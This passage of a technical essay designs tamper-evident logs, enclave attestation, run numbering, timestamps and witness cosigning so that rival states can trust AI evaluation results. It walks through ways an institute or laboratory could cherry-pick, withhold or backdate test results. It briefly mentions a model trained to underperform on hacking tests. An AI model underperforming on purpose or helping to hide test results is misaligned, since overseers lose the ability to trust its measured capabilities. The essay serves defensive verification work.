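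Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately. It objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped.

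The overlap shows that the copies differed only by chance, but a developer can still exploit that chance by publishing the higher score. The margins were roughly ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high. That is much closer to Arena's figure than to 100, although versions that really differ would give a developer a wider range of scores to choose from.

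Arena's better argument is that voting continues after a model's release, so later votes correct a lucky rating. Nothing similar corrects the institute's score of 12. Singh and colleagues want every submitted score published, with no way to retract it. Arena publishes results only for publicly available models. However, it planned to mark a rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel.

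### Announcing the test first

A registration entry announces an evaluation before it starts and sets a deadline for the result. In the example log it is entry 2:

```
  type              registration
  subject           state-a-lab/model-1
  model, test code,
  tasks, settings,
  scoring rule      as later repeated in entry 3
  release code      entry 0
  runs planned      1
  result due        6 March
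```

The release code should require the receipt for this entry before it accepts the model or the tasks, just as it requires the receipt for its own measurement. It compares the hashes in the registration with the model and tasks it receives, stops if they differ, and includes the registration number in the attested data. The log accepts one result for each planned run. After 6 March and any merge delay, anyone can check whether the log contains the result.

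The institute could try to get around this by registering something vague, such as "cyber evaluation, March", and later fitting whichever run it likes to that description. The hashes and the number of planned runs prevent this. It could also register twenty nearly identical tests, publish all the results and draw attention to one. The other nineteen would be in the log, but State C would have to look for them. It could also keep postponing the deadline, so the agreement should allow an extension only if the institute logs it, with a reason, before the original deadline.

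A laboratory that does not want to disclose the existence of an unreleased model could register it with a random number as the subject and a salted hash for the weights, then reveal what both refer to on release. The issuer, the number of runs and the deadline must stay public. If Meta had registered its 27 versions in such a log, outsiders would have known that the published rating was one of 27 without learning anything else about the other 26.

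### Numbering the runs

The enclave can also count test runs. Each time the release code starts a run, it adds one to a counter and includes the new number in the attestation. If State C has results for runs 1, 2 and 4, it knows that run 3 took place.

A gap in the numbering reveals a withheld run only if a later run is published. If an institute withholds run 4 and never publishes a run 5, there is no gap, so State C also needs to know the latest number. It can send the enclave a random value and ask for a signed reply containing both that value and the counter. Because the reply includes the random value, the enclave must have signed it after State C chose that value.

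The weak point is where the counter is kept. An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so it has to save the counter on the host's disk. Encryption stops the host from changing the saved file, but the host can keep an old copy:

1. The counter stands at 7, and the host copies the saved file.
2. Run 8 gives a score of 31.
3. The host shuts down the enclave, puts back the old file and starts the enclave again.
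4. The enclave reads 7 and begins another run 8, which gives a score of 12.

The institute publishes the second run 8, and the run numbers show no gap. It could get the same effect by starting two copies of the enclave from one file. It could also start a new enclave with a new key and a counter at zero, then claim that the old one had broken down.

One remedy is to keep the counter where the host can't rewind it. A security chip can hold a number that only goes up, but State A owns that chip too, so the log is a better place. The enclave logs a start entry before each run and waits for the receipt, and the entry's position serves as the run number. To reset this counter, the host would have to get the operator to remove an entry. The institute should also list its enclave keys in the log and record the last run number when it retires a key, so that a sudden restart of the count is visible.

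### Holding back the score until the log has it

The institute can choose between scores of 31 and 12 only if it sees them, and the release code can hide each score until the log has a record of it. When the test ends, the code hashes the score with a salt and sends the log a statement containing the hash. It waits for a receipt, checks that the receipt comes from the right log, and only then gives the score and the salt to the institute and the laboratory.

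The hash matters because the operator might side with State A. If the statement contained the score in plain text, the operator could read "31" and refuse the entry. With a salted hash, everyone who could block the entry has to decide without knowing the score.

#### CORDE

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of this kind, called CORDE. It is designed for AI agents that handle private data in an enclave but sometimes have to send part of it elsewhere, for example in a web search. Before any data leaves, the software in the enclave must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that the user can read. The ledger runs in separate enclaves, and the data leaves only after the ledger confirms that the record is a permanent part of its history. When the researchers deliberately made the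 ledger fail, the corresponding requests didn't go out.

Even with two genuine enclaves, the company running the service could declare data to one ledger and show the user another. CORDE therefore identifies each ledger by a public key that the ledger generates inside its enclave. The agent's enclave fixes that key when it starts and reports it to the user, who later checks the records against the same key. The ledger numbers each user's records consecutively and signs the latest number together with a random value from the user, so the user can detect if the last record has been dropped.

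The researchers ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Tasks took 154.34 seconds on average with declarations and 153.66 without them, an increase of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a record in the ledger. A ledger of three machines could handle about 877 declarations a second.

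That is far faster than an evaluation institute needs, but other parts of the design would have to change.

Most importantly, CORDE lets data stay inside the enclave without any record. This is ideal for private data, but State C is worried about test results that never leave the enclave. An evaluation system therefore needs one log entry when the test starts and another before the score leaves.

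CORDE's records are also private to each user, whereas every government must be able to read an evaluation log. Shiina and colleagues assume that a company will avoid causing errors its users can see, because it wants to keep their trust, but a state might accept such an error. CORDE also doesn't guarantee that its records stay available. If too many of the ledger's machines crash, a new ledger starts with a new key and users can no longer retrieve the old records. State A could benefit from such a crash if the lost ledger held the commitment to a 31. Rival states would need their own copies of the records, and protection for the ledger itself, since CORDE assumes that nobody can copy the ledger or roll it back while it runs.

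The laboratory may also guess the score without seeing it. If the test code moves on as soon as the model solves a task, a strong model finishes early, and anyone watching the machine's power use could tell. The release code should give every task the same amount of time and send nothing out until the end.

### Recording failed and aborted runs

If the laboratory cuts the power partway through a run, the enclave can't report the interruption, but the log still contains the run's start entry. Each start entry must be followed by a result or an entry that explains the failure. If neither appears by the deadline, readers count the run as aborted.

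The more retries the agreement allows, the more the laboratory can gain by aborting bad runs. If it knew each run's score before deciding whether to abort it, a laboratory that could abort two runs would have the same 47% chance of passing as one that could pick from three. Repeated aborts are also hard to blame on hardware faults. If real faults stop 5% of runs, independently of one another, three in a row should happen once in 8,000 tests.

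It may be possible to make retries pointless by making runs repeatable. Shiina and colleagues turned off random word choice and made the model's calculations independent of what else the machine was processing. The model then sent the same requests and gave the same final answers with and without declarations in all 723 tasks. If the institute fixed the randomness in the registration entry, a repeated run should give the same score, so aborting a run would gain nothing except time. This would be harder with a frontier model spread over many chips, and hacking tasks would need test machines that behave identically each time.

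The agreement should also say how to count the last abort. Counting it as a failed test would stop the laboratory from ending the test early, but the institute could then fail a model by supplying test code that crashes. Because the test code's hash is in the registration, the two states could rerun the code with another model and find out whether it caused the abort.

### What registration changed in medicine

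Drug companies used to face the same temptation as the institute, and medicine has the most experience with using registration to counter it. The US FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials to register them in a public database and report the results there within a year of collecting the main data.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the law applied. The share registered rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results in the database rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, sponsors published all 72 trials with positive results. They never published 10 of the 29 trials without positive results, and they published 7 with a misleading interpretation. After the law, they published all six trials without positive results, one with a misleading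 interpretation. Six trials is a small sample, and a company seeking approval already has a regulator reading its trials.

The reporting record is much worse across all the trials that the law covers. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% on time and 63.8% at all, which left 1,523 with no results. The US government reported the smallest share of its trials on time, 31.4%. By February 2024, sponsors had reported results for 77.4% of 20,855 trials, according to the consumer publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. In 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers.

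Weak enforcement probably explains some of this. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* reports that the agency sent only eight formal notices of noncompliance between 2017 and spring 2026 and never fined anyone. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October.

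Still, a duty to report seems to help even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results in the registry for 46% of the 1,091 trials it examined, and cites a rate of 77% for trials under a federal mandate. The two groups have different sponsors, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

The details of the American law would be useful to anyone drafting rules for an evaluation log. For its first ten years, people disagreed about which trials it covered, so nobody could say with confidence who was breaking it. A rule that took effect in 2017 tied the duty to report results to specific fields in the database, which let outsiders calculate which results were overdue. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists them publicly because the FDA doesn't. Sponsors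 are responsible for their own data, so a sponsor that enters the wrong completion date can't use the mistake as an excuse. But the database keeps one relevant field confidential, and DeVito and colleagues had to leave out trials where that field decided whether the law applied. An evaluation log should make public every field that affects whether a result is due.

A deadline can also produce empty entries. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a study, not yet peer reviewed at the time, which found that fewer than half of the European drug trials due to report in the EU's newer registry complied fully and on time. Some sponsors had uploaded summaries with no outcome data, or with a note that the analysis was still under way. An evaluation log could reject an entry that lacked both an outcome and a commitment to one, but a commitment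 to gibberish would go undetected until its opening date.

### Forty registrations and thirty-seven results

Suppose State C downloads the log at the end of the year and finds 40 registrations, each for one run and each past its deadline. It also finds 37 results, each matching a different registration. Of these, 33 are passes and 4 are fails.

State C can be sure that three announced tests have no logged result, and it knows which models they concerned and who was responsible for reporting. It should treat those three models as untested. It can also calculate that the overall failure rate is between 10% (4 of 40 models), if all three would have passed, and 17.5% (7 of 40), if all three would have failed.

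State C can't conclude that the three models failed. The institute may have cancelled the tests, the machine may have broken down, or the operator may have refused the entries. How suspicious State C should be depends on what it believes about the institute. Suppose 15% of all models fail. If only random faults cause results to go missing, a missing result has the same 15% chance of being a fail as any other. If the institute instead withholds half of its fails, and faults remove 2% of its passes, the chance is about 82%. Three missing results are too few to tell these two situations apart.

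Run numbers would help show whether the three missing tests were started. Suppose the log also contains four entries for aborted runs, each followed by a successful retry. The 37 results and 4 aborts account for 41 runs. If the latest run number is 41, the enclave never started the missing tests. If it is 44, three more runs started and nobody has explained what happened to them, so State C should ask about those.

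A complete set of results wouldn't prove much about the institute's honesty either. An institute could try out every test in secret, register only those it knew would turn out well, and publish 40 results for 40 registrations.

### Rehearsals outside the enclave

Registration, run numbers and receipts apply only to tests in the enclave. Running the full test elsewhere beforehand requires both the weights and the tasks, so normally neither the laboratory nor the institute can do it alone. If they work together, they can run the test on ordinary machines as often as they like, then register the version of the model that passes.

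The laboratory can write 100 similar hacking tasks on its own, test twenty versions of its model on them and submit the version with the lowest score. The agreement could hardly forbid this, because developers test their models constantly. The agreement could require the laboratory to list the internal tests it ran on the submitted model and on close variants, but State C could not directly check the list.

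Other evidence might reveal a rehearsal. Testing a large model takes computing time, which shows up in cloud bills and might one day show up in records that chips are required to keep. Employees may disclose it. Tests that use a public service leave traces there, which is how Singh and colleagues found Meta's 27 models. A record of the model's development like the one Atlas produces could show, for example, that the laboratory made twenty versions in the week before the test and submitted the seventeenth.

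Repeating the test is the most practical check. A score picked for its luck will usually get worse the second time, because the luck doesn't repeat. If each of the 37 results were the best of ten runs that differed only by luck, new runs would be worse by about 1.54 standard deviations on average, while chance alone would move that average by only about 0.2. A single model gives much weaker evidence, since a rise from 18 to 24 could easily be bad luck. The second test should use new tasks of the same difficulty, in case the laboratory has trained on the old ones. Repeating the test would not expose a model that the laboratory had trained to do badly on hacking tasks, because it would do just as badly again.

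## Proving when a result was produced

A registration with a deadline of 6 March helps State C only if State C can tell when the test took place. The date in the statement doesn't prove this, so State C needs outside evidence for two separate claims: that the result existed by a certain time, and that the test started after a certain time. Evidence that the result existed before the model's release on 10 March would rule out a test run on 20 March, and evidence that the test started in March would rule out a result reused from February.

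### How WoSign backdated certificates

Every website certificate contains a start date, which the certificate authority chooses. From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned new certificates that relied on SHA-1, a hash function that was no longer secure. Browsers rejected SHA-1 certificates with a start date after the ban, but some companies still wanted them for old equipment, such as payment terminals. A certificate authority could keep serving these customers by putting a 2015 start date on a certificate it made in 2016. Browsers would accept the certificate, and auditors would not notice the false date.

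Mozilla's 2016 report *WoSign and StartCom* concluded that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates. It identified 62 suspicious SHA-1 certificates dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday. WoSign's staff normally approved certificates of this type by hand during working hours, with a visible break for lunch, but the times on these 62 were spread over all 24 hours.

Six of the certificates each contained better evidence, a signed promise from a Certificate Transparency log dated 10 to 28 days after the certificate's start date. WoSign had to obtain the promise before it could put it in the certificate, so it must have finished the certificate later than it claimed. Of the 898 certificates WoSign had issued with embedded promises, only these six had a gap of more than 51 hours.

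The evidence was weaker for a certificate from StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. It was a SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, an Australian payment processor, and it was also dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Someone logged the certificate on 8 June 2016, the day after Tyro's previous one expired. The log entry proves only that the certificate existed by 8 June, so StartCom could have made it in December. Mozilla thought that unlikely, partly because the certificate mixed features of StartCom's old system and WoSign's in a way that investigators had seen in only one other StartCom certificate, also for Tyro.

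WoSign admitted that it should not have issued the six certificates, but blamed delays and a software bug. Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had broken the rules knowingly, and Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from both companies. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would do the same for certificates dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's faults. The cutoff relied on the start dates in certificates, which WoSign had falsified before, so Mozilla threatened to drop both companies permanently if it caught them backdating again. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) announced a plan to remove their remaining certificates from Firefox in January 2018.

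### Proving that a result existed by a certain time

#### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed a dating service that can't backdate a document even if it wants to. A customer sends the service the hash of a document. For request number *n*, the service signs a certificate C(*n*) that includes details of the previous request:

```
C(n) = (n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n))
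L(n) = (t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)))
```

Here *y* is the hash of the document, *t* is the time and *id* is the customer's number. When the next request arrives, the service identifies its sender to the previous customer. Anyone who doubts the date can ask that sender for their certificate, which should contain *y*(*n*), and then continue along the chain.

To backdate a document, the service would have to put its hash into a certificate that another customer already holds. Its only alternative is to invent a chain of customers long enough that the person checking gives up. Printing the service's current hash in a newspaper makes this much harder. The company Surety has used this method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) describes photographs from 2018 that show Surety's hash in the *New York Times*. To change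 an earlier entry undetected, Surety would have to replace every library's copy of that day's newspaper.

The chain proves only that a document came after one request and before another, so Haber and Stornetta recommend it for services that receive frequent requests. A log of evaluation results might go a week without a new entry, which would leave the date of a result uncertain by at least a week.

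#### Position in the log

The tree of hashes links entries in much the same way. The institute's result is entry 3, so it came after the registration in entry 2 and before entry 4. To turn this order into a date, State C needs a checkpoint that someone saved on a known day. If State D saved a checkpoint of the four-entry tree on 4 March, and the result is in that tree, the result existed by 4 March. The checkpoint also contains a time, but the operator supplies it and could have written a false one, so State C relies on State D's record of when it saved the checkpoint.

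#### Signed timestamps

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, specified a simpler method. The institute sends a timestamp authority a hash of its statement, so the authority never sees the statement itself. The authority signs the hash together with the time and a serial number, and returns the result, called a token. The token can also give the accuracy of the clock. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, State C can be sure which came first only if their times are more than two seconds apart.

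State C has to trust the authority to keep accurate time, act honestly and protect its signing key. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens with any date, which also casts doubt on the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token, or that users get tokens from two authorities. States A and B could each run an authority and require tokens from both, so that neither state could backdate a result alone.

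Tokens also need renewal if governments will rely on a result for many years. Someone who breaks the hash function or the signature method could forge old tokens. The institute can prevent this by using stronger methods to get a new token that covers the old one while the old methods are still secure.

#### Rekor's change

Rekor version 1 returned a signed timestamp with each entry, taken from the log's own clock. Version 2 doesn't, and Sigstore's announcement gives no reason. One likely reason is that the timestamp also served as a promise to add the entry, and that promise became unnecessary once Rekor began waiting until the entry was in the tree before replying. The log's operator also no longer has to vouch for the time of its own entries.

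Users of version 2 must add an RFC 3161 timestamp from a separate authority. Sigstore's certificates are valid only briefly, so State C has to know that the institute signed its statement before the certificate expired. One of NVIDIA's tools does not sign for version 2 if no timestamp authority is available, because nobody could verify the bundle. Sigstore runs both the public log and a public timestamp authority, so a user who accepts the defaults depends on one project for both, but the institute can choose a different authority.

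#### Several signers

Haber and Stornetta also proposed asking several people to sign a document's hash with the current time. The hash determines whom to ask, so a customer can't just choose friends. If a fraction ε of the people would lie and *k* of them are asked, a dishonest customer has to try about (1/ε)^*k* versions of the document before the hash selects only liars. If half the people would lie and ten are asked, that is about 1,000 versions. The institute could generate that many instantly by changing a salt. Making the attack infeasible would take about 80 signers.

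Perhaps only a few dozen governments and organisations would timestamp evaluation results, so it would be simpler to ask the same group every time. Witnesses, the independent parties who sign a log's checkpoints, can do this by including the time in each signature. Suppose five witnesses sign a checkpoint that covers a result, and State C thinks that at most two would lie. It can put the five times in order and use the middle one. At least one of the three earliest times comes from an honest witness, and that time is no later than the middle one, so the result must have existed by the middle time.

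| Evidence | Whom State C has to trust |
|---|---|
| Linked timestamps | A later customer who kept their certificate, or a newspaper archive |
| Position in the log | Someone outside the log who saved a checkpoint and recorded the date |
| RFC 3161 token | The timestamp authority; with two tokens, at least one of the two authorities |
| Witness times | At least three of five witnesses, if State C uses the middle time |

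### Proving that a test started after a certain time

An enclave can prove that a run finished no earlier than a given time by including a number that was published at that time and that nobody could have predicted. If the attested run includes a number published at noon on 2 March, the run can't have finished before then.

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times, for example every minute. Its operator might know the numbers in advance, so State B would not trust a beacon that State A ran alone. Each state could run its own beacon, and the enclave could hash the two numbers together. The combined value would be unpredictable as long as at least one state kept its number secret until the agreed time.

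The root hash of a recent checkpoint can also serve as the unpredictable value, because it depends on other people's entries. Haber and Stornetta use the same idea to stop their service from giving a document a future date, since the service can't know which hashes it will receive. However, the root is easier to predict when few parties use the log. If only the institute and the laboratory submit entries in a given week, they and the operator could work out the root ahead of time.

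#### Why an attestation needs a fresh value

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes what can happen without a fresh value. Before WhatsApp launched Private Processing, the security firm found that the attestation contained neither a time nor a random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could copy its attestation and connection keys, set up a fake server and show users the same attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding a random number from the user's device to every attestation.

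State C can't send the enclave a random number in this way, because it takes no part in the test and may read the result months later. A public number works for every later reader, as long as there is a reliable record of when it came out.

#### When the enclave has to read the number

The enclave must read the number before the test. Otherwise it could run the test in February, keep the score, and add a number from March just before signing the attestation. The release code should therefore wait for the number before it loads the model. Haber and Stornetta similarly note that a timestamp on a finished document can show only that nobody backdated it, while a timestamp included as the document is made limits its date in both directions. Their example is a telephone exchange that can't connect a call without data from the previous one.

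The release code should also use the number to set the order of the tasks and the model's random choices. Because the number comes out after the institute registers the test, the institute can't try many versions beforehand and register a lucky one, as it could if it chose the randomness itself.

### Reading the time inside an enclave

The enclave could also record when the test starts and ends, but if it takes the time from the host machine, State C has to trust State A.

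Meta's white paper on WhatsApp describes a way to avoid this. The AMD processors in its servers have a counter that only goes up and that the host can't influence. It measures elapsed time but not the date. When the enclave starts, it gets the date and time from an outside server using Network Time Security, a protocol that lets it check that the reply is genuine. From then on, it calculates the current time by adding the time elapsed on the counter to that starting time.

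The host can't change the server's reply but can delay it. Suppose the reply gives the time *t* and arrives *d* seconds after the enclave sent its request. The correct time on arrival is then between *t* and *t* + *d*. The enclave can measure *d* with its counter, so the release code could reject any reply that took more than a second.

A user's device also sends its time to Meta's service, which uses the later of that time and its own. This is sensible for checking expiry dates, because a slow clock would let expired software through, but it would be a mistake for the hacking test, because State B could supply a time after 10 March and make a valid test look late. The release code should instead get the time from a server in each state, record both times and stop if they differ by more than a few seconds.

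State C would still have to trust the chip maker and the time servers. Someone who stole an attestation key could write any start time into a false attestation, but they could not include a beacon's number before the beacon published it or add the result to a checkpoint that State D had already saved.

### A two-day window for the test

Suppose State D and several witnesses save a checkpoint every day at noon. The test could then go as follows:

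| Time | Event | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 09:00 | The institute logs its registration and names the beacon number due at noon on 2 March | The institute chose the number before anyone knew it |
| 2 March, 12:00 | The beacon publishes the number | The test started after this |
| 2 March, 12:04 | The release code reads the number and loads the model and tasks | Start of the test, by the enclave's clock |
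| 3 March, 17:40 | The test ends, and the release code logs the result as entry 3 | End of the test, by the enclave's clock |
| 4 March, 12:00 | State D and the witnesses save a checkpoint with four entries | The result existed by now |

State C can conclude that the test took place between noon on 2 March and noon on 4 March, even if it ignores the enclave's clock. If the institute also gets tokens from both states' timestamp authorities at 17:41 on 3 March, the window shrinks to less than 30 hours, though it can never be shorter than the test itself.

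#### A false earlier date

Suppose the institute runs the test on 20 March but dates the statement 3 March. Old beacon numbers stay public, so the institute can include the one from 2 March, and the beacon doesn't reveal the false date. But the log already has seven entries, so the late result becomes entry 7. None of the checkpoints saved before 20 March contains it, so State C has no evidence that the test came before the release.

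The operator could help by replacing entry 3 with the late result, but the checkpoint that State D saved on 4 March would expose the swap. If no outsider had saved a checkpoint between 4 and 20 March, the operator could rewrite that part of the log and sign new checkpoints with false times.

State C could not tell an honest institute that forgot to log its result until 20 March from a dishonest one. The agreement should count the test as late in either case, so that State C does not have to prove that anyone lied, as Mozilla had to with Tyro's certificate.

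#### An old result with a new date

Suppose instead that the release code doesn't require a beacon number and takes the time from the host. The laboratory finishes its model in early February, and the institute and State A's operator both want the model to pass. The operator makes a private copy of the log and adds the March registration to it as entry 2. The release code accepts the receipt because the operator's signature is genuine. The institute then runs the test ten times during February, keeps the run with a score of 12 and deletes the others.

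On 1 March the operator adds the same registration to the public log, again as entry 2, and on 3 March it adds the stored result. The attestation is genuine and all the hashes match. State D's checkpoint correctly shows that the result existed by 4 March, but nothing in the entry shows that the test took place a month earlier.

If the release code requires the beacon's number from 2 March, this plan fails, because no February run can contain that number. The institute and the operator would have to fit their ten runs into the two days between the number's publication and the saved checkpoint. If the test takes about 30 hours, they would need ten enclaves running at once, each with its own copy of the model.

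## Stopping the log from showing different histories to different readers

The February plan depended on a private copy of the log, which the operator signed with its usual key. An operator could maintain such a copy for months and show it only to chosen readers. Run numbers and registration deadlines would then give little protection, because both rely on everyone reading the same log.

### One log, two results

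Suppose State A runs the log, and State B's institute finds that the model solved 31 tasks, which is a fail. State A still wants State C to buy the model. It can't forge the institute's signature, so it bribes an employee there to sign a second statement, from another run with a score of 12. Both runs have genuine attestations. State A keeps two copies of the log, each showing a different one of the runs as the only run, and the release code accepts receipts from both copies.

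The operator now has the two trees of a split view, which differ only in entry 3: State B sees the 31 and State C the 12. Both governments receive the same inclusion proof, [c, g, l], because none of those three hashes depends on entry 3:

```
State B                          State C
d    = H(0x00 ‖ result of 31)    d′    = H(0x00 ‖ result of 12)
h    = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)           h′    = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d′)
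k    = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h)           k′    = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h′)
root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)           root′ = H(0x01 ‖ k′ ‖ l)
```

Each government finds its own root in a signed checkpoint, so only the two checkpoints together reveal the fraud.

Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, give two rules for comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints cover the same number of entries, they must have the same root. If one is later than the other, it must cover at least as many entries. A pair that breaks either rule is proof on its own:

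| State B's checkpoint | State C's checkpoint | What the pair proves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 entries, root | 7 entries, root′ | The operator signed two different logs |
| 9 entries, signed 21 March | 7 entries, signed 22 March | The log shrank, so the operator removed entries or keeps two logs |
| 7 entries, signed 21 March | 9 entries, signed 22 March | Nothing yet |

In the last case the operator can't produce a valid consistency proof, but it can stay silent and blame the network. It can also send a wrong proof and deny having sent it, because these proofs aren't signed. Chuat and colleagues therefore treat a missing proof only as a warning, which every recipient has to check independently.

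State C can turn the warning into proof if it has downloaded all nine entries. The nine entries produce the root that the operator signed for State C. The first seven produce root′, but the operator signed a different root for those positions in State B's checkpoint. Anyone with the entries can repeat the calculation, so each government should keep a full copy of them as well as the checkpoints.

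### Gossip between readers

Gossip is the exchange of checkpoints between readers to find a split view. Chuat and colleagues designed two gossip protocols for web browsers that need no new network. A browser sends a gossip message to each website it visits, and the site passes information from these messages to later visitors.

In the first protocol, each message is a single checkpoint. Browsers and sites each keep the largest one they have seen. When their checkpoints differ in size, both sides ask the log for a consistency proof and then discard the smaller checkpoint. This is safe because, once the two are known to be consistent, the larger one can expose any fault that the smaller one could.

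A message in the second protocol contains two checkpoints and the consistency proof that connects them. The site files these messages by tree size. If a browser's newest checkpoint covers 1,000 entries, the site looks for a stored message that starts from 1,000. With that message, the browser can move to the larger checkpoint without contacting the log. The recipient can check the proof immediately, so an attacker can't flood a site with false ones.

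The researchers simulated a year of traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of internet users taking part, or about 2.5 million browsers:

| | One checkpoint | Two checkpoints and a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra connections to the log, as a share of HTTPS connections | 8.58% | 0.0058% |
| Extra connections every two hours | about 602,000 | about 408 |
| Browsers with a checkpoint less than a day old | 74% | 70% |

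When browsers remembered which certificates they had already checked, fewer than 22% had a checkpoint that recent without gossip. The second protocol therefore spreads checkpoints nearly as well as the first with a tiny fraction of the overhead. But the simulation measured how quickly checkpoints spread, not how often browsers would catch an operator with two trees. It also assumed that no participant removes or alters messages.

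The IETF worked on a similar scheme in drafts by Linus Nordberg and others. Browsers would have shared checkpoints through websites. They would also have returned each promise to the site that sent it, so that the site's owner could spot a certificate it had never ordered. The drafts expired without becoming a standard.

*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes that routers and switches copy every unencrypted checkpoint that passes through them and send it to a separate machine, called a challenger. The challenger later asks the log to prove that this checkpoint is consistent with one the challenger fetched itself. The log's operator can't tell which challenger works for which router, so it doesn't know which version of the log to show. On one programmable network card, copying caused no measurable slowdown even when every packet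 contained a checkpoint. The researchers also traced routes from about 3,500 networks over 20 days and concluded that a few well-connected networks could protect a large share of internet users.

The method works only if browsers fetch checkpoints without encryption, but most internet traffic is now encrypted. Rival states could still borrow the idea of hiding who is requesting the log. If State B fetches the log through an ordinary cloud account in another country, State A's operator has to guess whether to show it the 31 or the 12.

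#### Why browsers did not adopt general gossip

Dahlberg and colleagues quote an earlier finding that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild". One obstacle is privacy. A browser that reports a broken promise also reveals which site its user visited, whereas sharing checkpoints reveals little because they are the same for everyone.

An attacker who controls a user's connection can also easily block gossip by keeping the user away from honest websites. The attacker can identify browsers that gossip by watching for their extra requests to the log, and could then target only those that don't gossip.

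Deployment was probably the biggest obstacle. Browsers update themselves, but the owners of millions of websites would have had to update their servers by hand, and the first to do so would have benefited little. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues add in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that other proposals needed changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication between many participants, or a blockchain.

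Chrome instead checks a small sample of the promises it receives. It sends Google the first part of a promise's hash, and Google returns every promise hash it has that starts with the same part, so Google can't tell which site the user visited. If the full hash isn't among those returned, Chrome reports the promise. Google compares promises with its own copies of the logs, so this check can expose a split view as well as a broken promise. It works because all Chrome users rely on the same copies, but State B would not accept copies kept by an American company.

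Gossip would be much easier for governments than for browsers. Thirty governments could each publish their latest checkpoint every day, and State C could compare them in seconds. But the comparison would come too late if State C had already approved the model. State C could wait a day before relying on a result, but it would detect the split only if it reached at least one government that had seen the other tree.

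### Getting witnesses to sign first

Witnesses compare checkpoints before any reader relies on them. A witness signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with the last one that witness signed, and readers reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

#### Collective signing

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, designed a system called CoSi in which thousands of witnesses produce one short signature. Each witness *i* has a private key *x*ᵢ and a public key *X*ᵢ = *G*^*x*ᵢ, where *G* is a public value and nobody can feasibly work out *x*ᵢ from *X*ᵢ. To sign a checkpoint *S*:

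1. Each witness picks a random number *v*ᵢ and sends *V*ᵢ = *G*^*v*ᵢ.
2. The operator multiplies these values together to get *V*, and sends every witness the checkpoint and *c* = H(*V* ‖ *S*).
3. Each witness checks *S* and replies with *r*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ − *c* · *x*ᵢ.
4. The operator adds up the replies to get *r*. The signature is the pair (*c*, *r*).

A reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get *X* and checks that

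```
H( G^r · X^c ‖ S ) = c
```

This holds because *G*^*r* · *X*^*c* equals *V*. The pair (*c*, *r*) is the same size for ten witnesses as for ten thousand. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them and the reader leaves out their keys.

The witnesses pass their values along a tree of connections, so the operator doesn't have to contact each one directly. In tests with a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between witnesses, 8,192 witnesses signed in slightly over two seconds on average. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The researchers ran all the witnesses on 32 physical machines, which probably made the largest tests slower than a real network would be. They also added CoSi to Google's Certificate Transparency software by changing about 315 lines of code.

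A log of evaluation results might have ten or twenty witnesses, so the operator can collect their signatures separately. Seven ordinary signatures take 448 bytes, and seven quantum-resistant ones of the type described earlier take about 17 kilobytes. Separate signatures also let each reader set its own conditions. For example, Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into geopolitical regions and requiring enough signatures from enough regions.

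#### Witnesses that never contact each other

Meiklejohn and colleagues removed the coordination between witnesses:

1. The operator sends each witness its new signed checkpoint.
2. The witness checks the signature and replies with the latest checkpoint it has stored.
3. The operator sends a consistency proof between the two.
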